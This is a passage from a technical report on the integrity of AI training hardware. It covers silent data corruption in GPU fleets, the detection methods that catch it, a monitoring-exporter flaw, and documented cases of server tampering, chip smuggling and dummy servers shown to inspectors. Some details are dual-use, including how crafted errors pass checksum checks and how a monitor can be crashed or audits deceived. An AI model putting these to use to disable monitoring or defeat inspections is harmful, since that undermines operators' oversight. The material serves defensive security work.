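| Alibaba | More than 1 million CPUs, 32 months | 3.61 faulty CPUs per 10,000 | Manufacturer's test programs |
| Meta | Its whole fleet, since 2018 | About 1 per 1,000 devices | Tests and analysis of program errors |
| Meta (Llama 3) | 16,384 GPUs, 54 days | 6 interruptions | Investigation of failed runs |
| Google (Gemini) | TPU clusters, size not published | One event every one to two weeks | Replay of training steps |
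| ByteDance (Aegis) | 35 million GPU-hours, jobs of about 10,000 GPUs | 18 incidents, 13 faulty GPUs | Checks inside the calculation |
| ByteDance (SDCHunter) | A large GPU cluster, period not published | 40 faulty GPUs | Replay of training steps |

Dividing by GPU-hours makes two of these rows easier to compare. Llama 3 used about 21 million GPU-hours and had one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Aegis recorded one incident per 1.9 million. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one incident every eight days, which is close to Google's figure.

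The match is partly coincidental, because the companies counted different things. All six of Meta's incidents stopped the run, but only three of ByteDance's 18 caused a visible failure. The other 15 would probably have kept corrupting the model unnoticed.

ByteDance also screened its GPUs before training, so its figure leaves out the chips it had already rejected. As staff removed faulty GPUs, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second.

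### Tests before and during service

Operators first check new hardware with burn-in, running it under heavy load so that weak parts fail before they do real work. Historically, each CPU got a few hours of burn-in and later checks covered only a sample, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*.

Burn-in seems to be a poor filter for GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found only 25 percent of ByteDance's confirmed faults during burn-in. Another 25 percent appeared within two months of deployment, 10 percent within six months and 40 percent after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests the cause is electrical stress, which slowly changes the resistance of heavily used circuits. These percentages come from a few dozen GPUs at one company, and Alibaba's CPUs showed the opposite pattern, so other fleets may age differently.

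Chips wear out, so operators have to keep testing them. Meta does this with two systems. Fleetscanner runs long tests on "drained" machines, which have no other work at the time, usually during firmware upgrades or repairs. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work.

Meta (2022) reported that the short tests found 70 percent of corruptions within 15 days. The other 30 percent needed the long tests, which at that time reached each machine about every six months. By 2025 Meta had cut the interval to between 45 and 60 days.

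The two kinds of test overlap, but each finds some defects that the other misses. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Fleetscanner caught 93 percent of one family of defects, including 23 percent that only it found. Ripple alone found the remaining 7 percent.

Meta's third system, Hardware Sentinel, analyses the errors that ordinary programs report to the operating system, rather than running tests, and looks for processor cores that produce too many of them. Meta says it outperforms test-based methods by 41 percent. When Zheng and colleagues tried the same approach on ByteDance's GPUs, it caught only 17.5 percent of the faulty ones.

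GPU makers supply diagnostic programs, and ByteDance's estimates of the share of faulty GPUs these find vary widely. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives about 70 percent, and Zheng and colleagues give 30 percent. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, but all eight had passed the same kind of screening before they entered service, so their faults were harder to detect. The 70 percent figure is therefore the better guide for newly delivered GPUs, and the lower figures are better for GPUs already in service.

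Some faults depend on the numbers in the calculation and appear only occasionally. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU that they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues measured how often each faulty GPU failed when it repeated the work that had first exposed the fault. The rate ranged from every time to once in 100 million, so no test of fixed length can find every such fault.

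Restarting a machine can also let a faulty GPU pass its tests. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU that diagnostics had flagged for a memory fault. It then passed every offline test, but the fault returned a month later.

Burn-in can also miss machines that compute correctly but slowly. *GUARD*, a system for finding them, times machines during training and tests them again before the next job. Finding slow machines matters because thousands of GPUs wait for the slowest one at each step.

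### Replaying a step on other machines

When a training run crashes or its loss (the measure of a model's error) jumps, the cause may be a bug, numerical instability or a faulty chip. Engineers at ByteDance once restarted a run ten times from the same saved point. The loss jumped in six of the ten runs, each time at a different step. A programming error would usually cause the jump at the same step, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

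Engineers can settle such questions by giving the same work to two groups of GPUs and comparing the results bit by bit, but only if healthy machines produce identical results. By default they do not, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

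In a large cluster, the order of communication can change when a network card fails or traffic shifts. ByteDance therefore fixes this order, along with the choice of algorithms and the sequence of random numbers. Zheng and colleagues found that doing so changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 percent.

SDCHunter then works in two stages:

1. It splits the cluster into two halves that each run the same model on the same data, and it hashes the results that pass between sections of the model. A mismatch identifies a suspicious group of machines. This takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job resumes without that group within an hour.
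2. It repeats the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result. The first result that differs identifies the GPU, usually within another hour.

Comparing every intermediate result across the whole cluster would be far too slow. Hashing after each operation added 684 percent to the running time, while hashing only at the boundaries added about 4 percent. Detailed monitoring also changed the timing enough to make some faults appear less often.

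SDCHunter found all of the confirmed faulty GPUs in the team's comparison, but these seem to be the same 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had already identified. SDCHunter's 91 percent success rate on errors that the team inserted deliberately is a fairer measure.

Replay also assumes that at least one group is healthy. If the groups disagree and there is no majority, the system adds a third group on spare machines. If every group makes the same mistake, the results match and the comparison does not detect it.

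Meta has a method that repeats randomly chosen training steps on spare "shadow" machines, even when no alarm has been raised, and stops the run if the results differ. This could catch errors that never show up in the loss, but it needs extra machines and major changes to the training software.

Waiting for the training loss to reveal a hardware fault is risky. Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 percent, and at first the loss moved by less than 5 percent. They summarise *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of models trained on machines with real defects, as finding that a model's parameters can drift badly while the loss looks normal. Amazon's *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is, so a chip that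 barely affects one run could ruin another.

### Error counters and telemetry

GPUs continuously report their temperature, clock speed, power use and memory errors. These readings, called telemetry, are useful for finding a GPU that is overheating or has stopped responding, but much less useful for detecting silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues compared faulty and healthy GPUs and found no difference in clock speeds, temperatures or status registers, and no link between the number of memory errors and wrong results.

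Error-correcting code (ECC) protects data in memory, not the circuits that do arithmetic, and it may also miss errors in memory. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source of silent corruption because ECC protects it, but Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory that ECC had not reported.

Operators usually collect telemetry with NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a program that publishes a server's GPU readings over the network. Researchers at the security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers whose readings anyone could access. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that the servers held over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and belonged to nearly 300 organisations.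 The GPUs included B300s, the model in the server from the first section.

The readings were unencrypted and required no password. They showed each GPU's model and unique identifier, how busy it was, and whether it had errors. An attacker could use this to pick a valuable target, or a GPU that already reports errors, where a few more would attract less attention.

Lava also found a flaw, CVE-2026-47483, in the exporter's debugging pages. A sender can hold a request to these pages open indefinitely, so many simultaneous requests can exhaust the server's memory and crash the exporter. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs' health, and the extra load could slow jobs on the same machine. About a quarter of the exposed servers offered the pages. NVIDIA published a notice on 28 July 2026, and version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw.

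CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, rates the flaw's effect on availability as high and its effect on integrity as none. An attacker can stop the readings but not falsify them. Operators should investigate any monitor that stops reporting and keep the exporter off the public internet.

### Checks inside the calculation

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and there is a cheap way to check the product. Take these two:

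`A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]`

`B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]`

Their product is `AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]`. Its columns add up to 62 and 72. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying that short row by B gives the same two numbers:

`[4, 6] B = [4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72]`

If a faulty GPU returns 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73 and no longer matches. Any single wrong entry causes a mismatch like this. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while checking the result takes a million, plus some additions.

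Two errors in one column can cancel out. If the GPU returns 20 instead of 19 and 42 instead of 43, the first column still adds up to 62. Checking the rows as well would catch this, but the wrong product `[[20, 21], [42, 51]]` passes both checks because its errors cancel in every row and every column. Accidental errors are unlikely to form that pattern, though someone who knows the check could easily produce it.

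The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a random check in the 1970s that is much harder to fool. The tester picks a column r of random 0s and 1s and compares two results:

`A(Br) = Cr`

Here C is the product the GPU returned. The two sides always match if C is correct, and match with probability at most one half if it is wrong.

To see why, let D be the difference between C and the true product. The two sides match only when Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, which is multiplied by a random digit of r that is either 0 or 1. Whatever the other digits are, changing this one changes Dr, so at most one of its two values can make Dr zero.

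In the example, D is `[[1, -1], [-1, 1]]`. The check misses the error when r is (0, 0) or (1, 1) and catches it when r is (1, 0) or (0, 1), which is exactly one half. Repeating the check with new random digits shrinks the chance of a miss:

`P(miss in k rounds) ≤ (1/2)^k`

After twenty rounds, the chance that a wrong answer passes is less than one in a million. The tester has to choose r after the GPU returns its answer, and an untrusted GPU must not do the checking.

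The bound assumes exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Suppose again that a chip keeps three significant digits, and that one column of the true product contains 1,234, 1,173 and 1,332, which add up to 3,739. A healthy chip stores 1,230, 1,170 and 1,330, which add up to 3,730, so the check is off by 9 even though nothing is wrong. Rounding can change each entry by as much as 5, so the tester has to accept a difference of up to 15.

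If a fault then turns 1,230 into 1,240, the sum becomes 3,740. This is closer to the expected value than the sum without the fault, so the check misses the error. A fault that turns 1,230 into 1,930 gives a difference of 691, which the check catches easily.

AI training makes this worse because it often uses bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Lei and colleagues found that rounding could completely hide the errors they inserted. However, GPUs that multiply in bfloat16 add up the results in float32, a more precise format, before rounding the final answer. Aegis takes its sums before that rounding. For a version using bfloat16 sums to detect errors as reliably, the errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger. In production, the bfloat16 sums located no incidents.

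When a difference exceeds the limit, Aegis saves the suspicious numbers, recalculates them during a pause and doubles the limit. If no more suspicious results appear for a while, it halves the limit. It reports a fault only when the recalculation gives a different answer.

Another Aegis check adds even less overhead because it uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again later. Aegis keeps a short fingerprint of each version and compares the two. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes SpareTrain, another system that uses this repeated work, along with idle GPU time, to reduce the overhead of a complete second calculation.

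Aegis checked only a sample of the matrix products, which limited the slowdown of ByteDance's largest jobs to 0.86 percent. It found all eight machines with known faults, given ten training runs on each, but no single check found all eight. In production, it missed at least one faulty GPU because the error occurred in a part of the calculation that it did not cover.

### Telling a fault from an attack

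Fleet measurements are good evidence of how often chips fail by accident. They cannot be used to estimate how many chips someone has altered, because each method relies on a wrong or inconsistent result. A Trojan that leaks a key while computing correctly produces neither. A Trojan in every chip of a production run could give the same wrong answer on both sides of a replay. It would also pass a fingerprint comparison if it made the same change both times, whereas fingerprints catch accidental faults partly because those faults are intermittent.

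ByteDance's checks also run on the GPUs they check, so malicious firmware could fake the sums, just as it could fake a hash of the model's weights.

When a check finds a fault, the cause is much more likely to be an accident than tampering. In the fleet of 80,000 GPUs from the previous section, about 80 would be faulty at Meta's rate. If an attacker has altered one more, and its errors are as easy to detect as the others', the chance that any given alarm comes from the altered GPU is one in 81, or about 1.2 percent.

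Symptoms are little help in telling tampering from ordinary faults. A Trojan's trigger makes a GPU fail only when it receives certain numbers, but Zheng and colleagues found ordinary faulty GPUs that also fail only within particular ranges of values. Bit flips that an attacker causes by hammering memory look like failing memory. Software bugs can also be mistaken for hardware faults, and one of Aegis's alarms came from a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong place. Of 21 weaker warnings, 11 came from GPUs that staff confirmed as faulty, and six came from a single GPU in which offline tests found no fault.

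Patterns across many machines are more informative than a single alarm. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and saw three different wrong answers: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. If a dozen GPUs from one delivery all gave the same wrong answer to the same input, worn-out circuits would be an unlikely cause. A design mistake could still be responsible, so the operator would need to compare them with GPUs from other deliveries and ask the maker about known flaws.

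That investigation requires the suspect hardware. Alibaba kept 27 of its hundreds of faulty CPUs for detailed study and returned the rest to the manufacturer. Returning chips is sensible for ordinary defects, but if they were tampered with at the factory, it gives the evidence to the company that would have to explain the tampering. The team that handles the alert should therefore save the exact inputs that triggered it, as ByteDance does, and keep a few suspect chips from each delivery for an independent laboratory.

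## Documented cases of tampering, substitution and deceived inspectors

A suspect chip becomes a public case only when someone examines it and publishes the result. Investigators have done this a few times for servers and network equipment. There are also public accusations that nobody has backed with a physical specimen.

In the table, "confirmed" means that internal documents, a guilty plea, an official finding or a published technical analysis supports the claim. "Alleged" means that nobody has proved the claim, and "denied" means that the accused party rejects it.

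| Case | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NSA interceptions, published 2013–2014 | US agents opened shipments and added implants | Confirmed by leaked documents |
| Supermicro boards, 2018 | Chinese agents added a chip to server boards | Alleged and denied |
| iLOBleed, 2021 | Attackers replaced the BMC firmware on HPE servers | Confirmed by technical analysis |
| CVE-2024-54085, 2025 | Attackers exploited a flaw in BMC firmware | Confirmed by the US government, without details |
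| NVIDIA H20, 2025 | The chip may contain a backdoor | Alleged and denied |
| Trackers in AI server shipments, 2025 | US agents hid location trackers in boxes and servers | Alleged, from unnamed sources |
| New Jersey warehouse, 2025 | Smugglers relabelled NVIDIA boards as adapters | Alleged in a court paper, with guilty pleas in the wider investigation |
| Supermicro-linked smuggling, 2026 | Smugglers showed dummy servers to inspectors | Alleged, with one guilty plea from three defendants |

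### Equipment intercepted on its way to the buyer

In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a catalogue of surveillance tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool, DEITYBOUNCE, hid in the start-up firmware of Dell PowerEdge servers. Another, IRONCHEF, combined altered firmware on HP ProLiant servers with an added hardware component that communicated by radio. The catalogue shows that the agency had implants for ordinary commercial servers, but not how often it used them.

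In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA report from 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. According to the report, agency staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, took them to a secret location, installed implants that would call back to the agency, repacked the devices and sent them on. Photographs show staff opening a box from the American network equipment company Cisco. One implant called back several months later and gave the agency access to a foreign network. Cisco's chief executive wrote to President Obama to complain.

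This is the best-documented example of tampering in transit. The US government has not described the programme publicly, but the agency wrote the report for its own staff and had no reason to invent the account. Agency staff resealed the boxes, so an intact package is weak evidence that the hardware inside is untouched. The agency targeted particular customers, so random inspection of Cisco's products would almost certainly have found nothing.

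### Bloomberg's report of implants on Supermicro boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. They reported that Chinese agents had added a chip about the size of a grain of rice to the American company Supermicro's server boards during manufacture in China. The chip supposedly gave attackers access through the BMC. They wrote that the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 people had confirmed parts of the story.

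Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the allegation in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, which tested current boards and older versions of the kind sold to Apple and Amazon and found no malicious hardware.

Joe FitzPatrick, one of the few experts named in the Bloomberg article, later said he doubted it because it closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to a reporter. In 2021 Bloomberg published a longer account with more sources, which Supermicro also denied.

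Bloomberg never produced an altered board, a photograph or X-ray of the chip, a copy of its code, or a named victim who confirmed the discovery. The attack is plausible, because a small part with access to the BMC's firmware could do much of what the article describes. But if altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, many engineers would have had a chance to find one, and none has surfaced in eight years. The story is therefore unlikely to be true as Bloomberg told it. A smaller incident that investigators kept secret remains possible, though outsiders could not tell whether it happened.

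### Implants and exploited flaws in firmware

The evidence of malicious firmware is firmer. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz published an analysis of iLOBleed, an implant it had found in the BMCs of HPE servers in use. The implant repeatedly wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. It affected older models whose BMCs lacked a hardware root of trust to check the firmware at start-up.

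Security companies have also found implants in the main start-up firmware. In 2018 ESET described LoJax, the first UEFI implant known to have been used in real attacks. In 2022 Kaspersky described another, MoonBounce, which it had found on a single machine. Both discoveries depended on security tools that could already read firmware from customers' machines. An implant on a server without such a tool would have been much more likely to go unnoticed.

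The most important recent case involves BMC firmware from American Megatrends. A flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker get past the BMC's login check. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, "based on evidence of active exploitation". NIST's vulnerability record, *CVE-2024-54085*, lists 16 July as the deadline for fixing the flaw or stopping use of the product.

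Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, wrote that it may be the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue. The company had shown in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could survive on a rented server from one customer to the next. The listing shows that BMC attacks happen outside the laboratory, but it proves less than iLOBleed does. CISA's notice does not identify the victims or the attackers, or report that anyone installed an implant. It also does not link the attacks to AI servers, although the same firmware is common in them.

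### China's questions about the H20

The dispute most relevant to AI hardware concerns the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited a proposal by US lawmakers to require location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly called NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

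NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in a blog post that hackers could find and use a built-in "kill switch". A social media account with ties to Chinese state television repeated the accusation in August. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and before the end of the month the press reported that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to stop work on it.

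The regulator based its accusation on what the United States might want in a chip, and published no test of an H20. Its motives were mixed, since China also wanted its companies to buy domestic accelerators. An independent laboratory can't fully check NVIDIA's denial either, because that would require comparing the chip with its layout, which the company doesn't publish.

NVIDIA has since worked on software that could report where its chips are, which it presents as optional for customers. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, interprets this as a tacit admission that smuggling is serious enough to need a technical solution. A location feature that customers knowingly install is different from a backdoor, but Chinese buyers may still distrust it.

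In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers at risk of diversion to China. Some were on the shipping boxes, and others were inside the packaging or the servers themselves. A tracker hidden inside a server meets the definition of an implant, even if it only reports its position. If the report is right, a government has already opened AI servers in transit and added parts, much as the NSA did with network equipment. Reuters did not describe any device that would alter a calculation or copy a model.

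### Counterfeit and relabelled accelerators

Repair technicians have reported fake consumer graphics cards, including cards sold as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 that contained an older chip with altered markings. Chinese workshops also openly sell genuine RTX 4090s on new circuit boards with twice the original memory. There is much less public evidence of counterfeit data-centre accelerators. These cost more, so sellers have more reason to fake them, but buyers often purchase whole servers and run them hard from the first day, so they would soon notice a fake.

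Sellers in the smuggling cases have the opposite aim of making an expensive accelerator look like a cheap part. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a court filing from November 2025, gives the clearest description. Tyler Fox is a special agent at the US Department of Commerce, which enforces the export rules. The complaint accuses Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia technology company, of joining a conspiracy to send NVIDIA hardware to China.

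On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent entered a warehouse in New Jersey and watched two men cover NVIDIA's labels with new ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, apparently a brand that doesn't exist. One of the men said the change was for "export purposes". The next day, agents found that someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New stickers gave false serial numbers and described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Export filings for similar shipments declared that the goods needed no licence and left their control classification blank.

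The owners believed that the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million for their return, but insisted on checking them first. Six inspectors, at least four from Yuan's company, opened every box and compared the contents with photographs and an inventory. The inventory included 91 boards with eight H200 GPUs each, or 728 GPUs. Legitimate buyers typically accept a delivery without any technical check.

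Commerce agents eventually detained hardware worth about $30.3 million. They could not determine the model of 23 boards because of the altered labels. Such labels could also mislead operators, whose staff often check the label against an invoice first. A working GPU's certificate would still identify it as an NVIDIA product, but an inspector has to power on the GPU to read it.

Yuan is presumed innocent unless convicted, and in January 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice listed him as in custody awaiting further proceedings. The Cipher Brief reports that, in the wider investigation, the Houston company Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports involving at least $160 million in H100 and H200 GPUs. Their pleas confirm the smuggling but not every detail of the complaint against Yuan.

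Nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone altered the chips' circuits or firmware. The hardware was genuine, but its labels and paperwork were false, so a later buyer could not rely on them to trace the chips' history.

### Dummy servers

The largest alleged deception involved entire servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who had worked as a contractor for Supermicro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* values the servers at about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025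 alone.

According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be their final user. A shipping company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To deceive Supermicro's compliance staff during visits, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies of the real ones.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's staff recorded 2,107 servers when they inspected one of these warehouses in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China.

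Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared that December for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking them beforehand. They used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, then put the dummies into Supermicro boxes. According to EconoTimes, Sun also posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

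*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers, reports that the compliance team paused shipments and started audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. The indictment is more favourable to the compliance team than Rybicki, an outside commentator quoted in Fortune (2026), who described a "Potemkin warehouse" that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect.

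On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

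Sun's plea and the surveillance images make it very likely that someone staged dummies for the Commerce inspection. The claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

Inspectors could have done a better check simply by powering on a few servers and requesting a report signed with an NVIDIA key, which a non-working copy cannot produce. If every server was a dummy, checking one would have been enough. If half were real, five chosen at random would have had a 97 percent chance of including a dummy. A smuggler might hide a small computer in a dummy and relay the request to a real server in China, but this is much harder than moving a sticker.

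### Other ways to pass an inspection

Inspectors in Taiwan appear to have had the evidence they needed but not acted on it. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted managers over the sale of Supermicro servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that eight people were indicted, while Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports nine. According to Tom's Hardware, an inspection in September 2025 found that the site could not run the 130 servers on order, but the sale went ahead. If each server drew as much power as a DGX B300, the site would have needed almost 1.9 megawatts, not counting cooling. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

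A smuggler could also pass an inspection with real servers. The Cipher Brief summarises press reports that smugglers set up "phantom data centers" in Southeast Asia, waited until inspectors had approved them, then dismantled the servers and carried them into China. NVIDIA said it had seen no substantiation of this, and no published court case confirms it, so the reports remain disputed. Even if they are false, passing an inspection does not show where a server will be a month later.

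Companies tried to address this with more checks. Fortune (2025) cited a report that NVIDIA had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had their servers. The dummies were allegedly built to pass this kind of audit.

Simpler checks on the buyer have sometimes worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three defendants who allegedly sought chips to ship through Thailand. The seller could not verify the Thai end user and never completed the sale. By contrast, EconoTimes reports that the buyer in a Florida case was a property company that had never completed a property deal.

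Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports an official total of 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations. It also reports that US agents inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025. The authorities have announced no charges against the company and did not give the inspection's result in their statement.

### The argument about shared data centres

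Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published by the legal and security outlet Lawfare, that shared data centres make physical tampering easier. Sara Shah is a former US Commerce Department official, and Tal Feldman is a law student who has worked as an AI engineer in government.

In colocation data centres, several companies rent racks under one roof. Shah and Feldman say colocation accounts for over 90 percent of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Chinese and American companies are expanding in the same Southeast Asian markets, where space is scarce, and landlords rarely tell customers who their neighbours are. Short-term contractors constantly replace servers. A neighbour or a technician could therefore plant a listening device near a rack or swap a component for an altered one.

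Shah and Feldman argue that the opportunity exists, but they cite no case in which anyone used it. In their opening example, US officials shut down a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared surveillance.

The argument is strongest for technicians, whose work already involves opening the machines, and weaker for neighbouring customers, who would have to get past locked racks and cameras. Shah and Feldman also imagine a company training its most advanced model one rack away from a Chinese customer, but the largest training clusters usually fill whole buildings. The risk is more realistic at a smaller site that runs a finished model for users, where the weights are just as valuable. Shah and Feldman advise AI companies to find out who their neighbours are, a simple precaution even if the threat turns out to be rare.

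### What the lack of a confirmed case is worth

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious implant or hardware Trojan in an AI accelerator. The confirmed implants were in ordinary servers and network equipment, and most were firmware implants. The evidence on AI hardware supports claims of widespread smuggling, false labels and, probably, dummy servers.

The lack of public reports of tampered accelerators is weak evidence that accelerators have not been tampered with. The NSA's programme was secret, and the public learned about it only through documents leaked years after the interceptions. Few people can check a chip thoroughly, because doing so destroys it and requires the maker's layout. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A company that finds an implant may fear for its customers and share price, and investigators may ask it to say nothing while they watch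 the intruder. CISA did not name a victim when it announced that attackers were exploiting BMCs.

The formula for sampling a fleet also helps to estimate how strongly an absence of published cases suggests that tampering is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an independent 1 percent chance that someone finds each altered machine and publishes the discovery. If there are 10 altered machines in the world, the chance that all of them stay secret is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. If there are 300, it is about 5 percent. The absence of published cases is therefore stronger evidence against widespread tampering than against an operation aimed at one customer. A Trojan that no existing test can detect would have a chance of discovery close to zero.

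Some of the people who could find a hardware backdoor also have strong reasons to publish it. The Chinese government had H20 chips and capable laboratories, and proof of a backdoor would have been very valuable to it because it would have supported an accusation the government had already made. Having made its suspicion public, it also had less reason to keep a discovery secret for its own use. Independent researchers have a similar incentive to publish because discoveries bring them attention. Kate published the fuse flaw in NVIDIA's mining card, and a deliberate backdoor would have attracted far more attention. But these people mostly examine chips that anyone can buy, and would never see a server altered for a single AI company.

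## Supply-chain records, acceptance checks and outside audits

If someone alters a server meant for one AI company, that company is probably the only one able to notice. It has several chances to do so before the server's first job, and more whenever the server returns from repair or passes to a new customer. This table follows one server, such as a DGX B300, from the purchase order onwards.

| Step | What the operator does | What this would catch | What could still pass |
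|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Checks owners, factories and dealers | Shell companies, unauthorised dealers | An honest supplier that a state has infiltrated |
| Bills of materials | Obtains lists of the parts, firmware and software | Banned parts, code with known flaws | Anything the maker left out or didn't know about |
| Factory enrolment | Obtains the identity of each device in the order | Counterfeits, used chips sold as new | A genuine chip with altered circuits |
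| Shipping | Uses numbered seals and a custody record | Careless opening, unexplained delays | An intruder who can copy the seals |
| Arrival | Compares the server with images and the parts list | Added or missing boards, false labels | Changes inside a chip or sealed module |
| Firmware comparison | Requests signed measurements | Replaced or outdated firmware | Flaws in approved firmware, parts that cannot report |
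| Test period | Runs the server under heavy load | Many defective or mislabelled parts | Rare faults, inactive Trojans |
| Admission to the cluster | Issues credentials only after every check | Servers that skipped a step | Changes made after admission |
| Repair or new tenant | Repeats the relevant checks | Swapped modules, leftover firmware | Anything the checks missed the first time |

### Suppliers and parts lists

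The usual American guide to vetting suppliers is NIST's SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*. It treats tampering, counterfeits and careless suppliers as risks for an organisation to manage at three levels. Senior managers set the policy and decide how much risk to accept. Each business unit identifies the products it depends on most, and the people who run each system write a plan for it. The guide also lists controls, including supplier reviews, records of origin, tamper detection, inspections and rules for disposal.

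In an AI company, senior managers might allow purchases only from the maker or its authorised dealers. The data-centre team might then treat GPUs, BMCs and DPUs as critical and inspect them more closely than cables. This helps an operator decide where to focus its effort, but an operator that followed the guide carefully could still install an altered server if its inspections were weak.

Suppliers' answers are also hard to compare. Matthew Areno, an Intel engineer, said the industry has no standard way to describe the stages of a chip's supply chain (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*). He uses seven stages of his own, from concept to deployment. Intel's teams analysed threats so differently that they struggled to exchange results.

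A bill of materials lists the components in a product, and operators need separate lists for hardware, firmware and software. When CISA reported attacks on American Megatrends' BMC firmware in 2025, operators whose lists named the firmware's supplier could look up the affected servers. Operators without such lists had to investigate each model, because they couldn't tell from a server's brand who wrote its BMC firmware.

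Some server makers sign a list of the installed parts and tie it to the security chip on the server's board. When the server arrives, software reads the parts' serial numbers and compares them with the list. NIST worked with engineers from companies including Dell, HPE, HP and Intel on its 2022 guide to checking delivered computers. NIST notes that some makers could not take part in every scenario it demonstrated.

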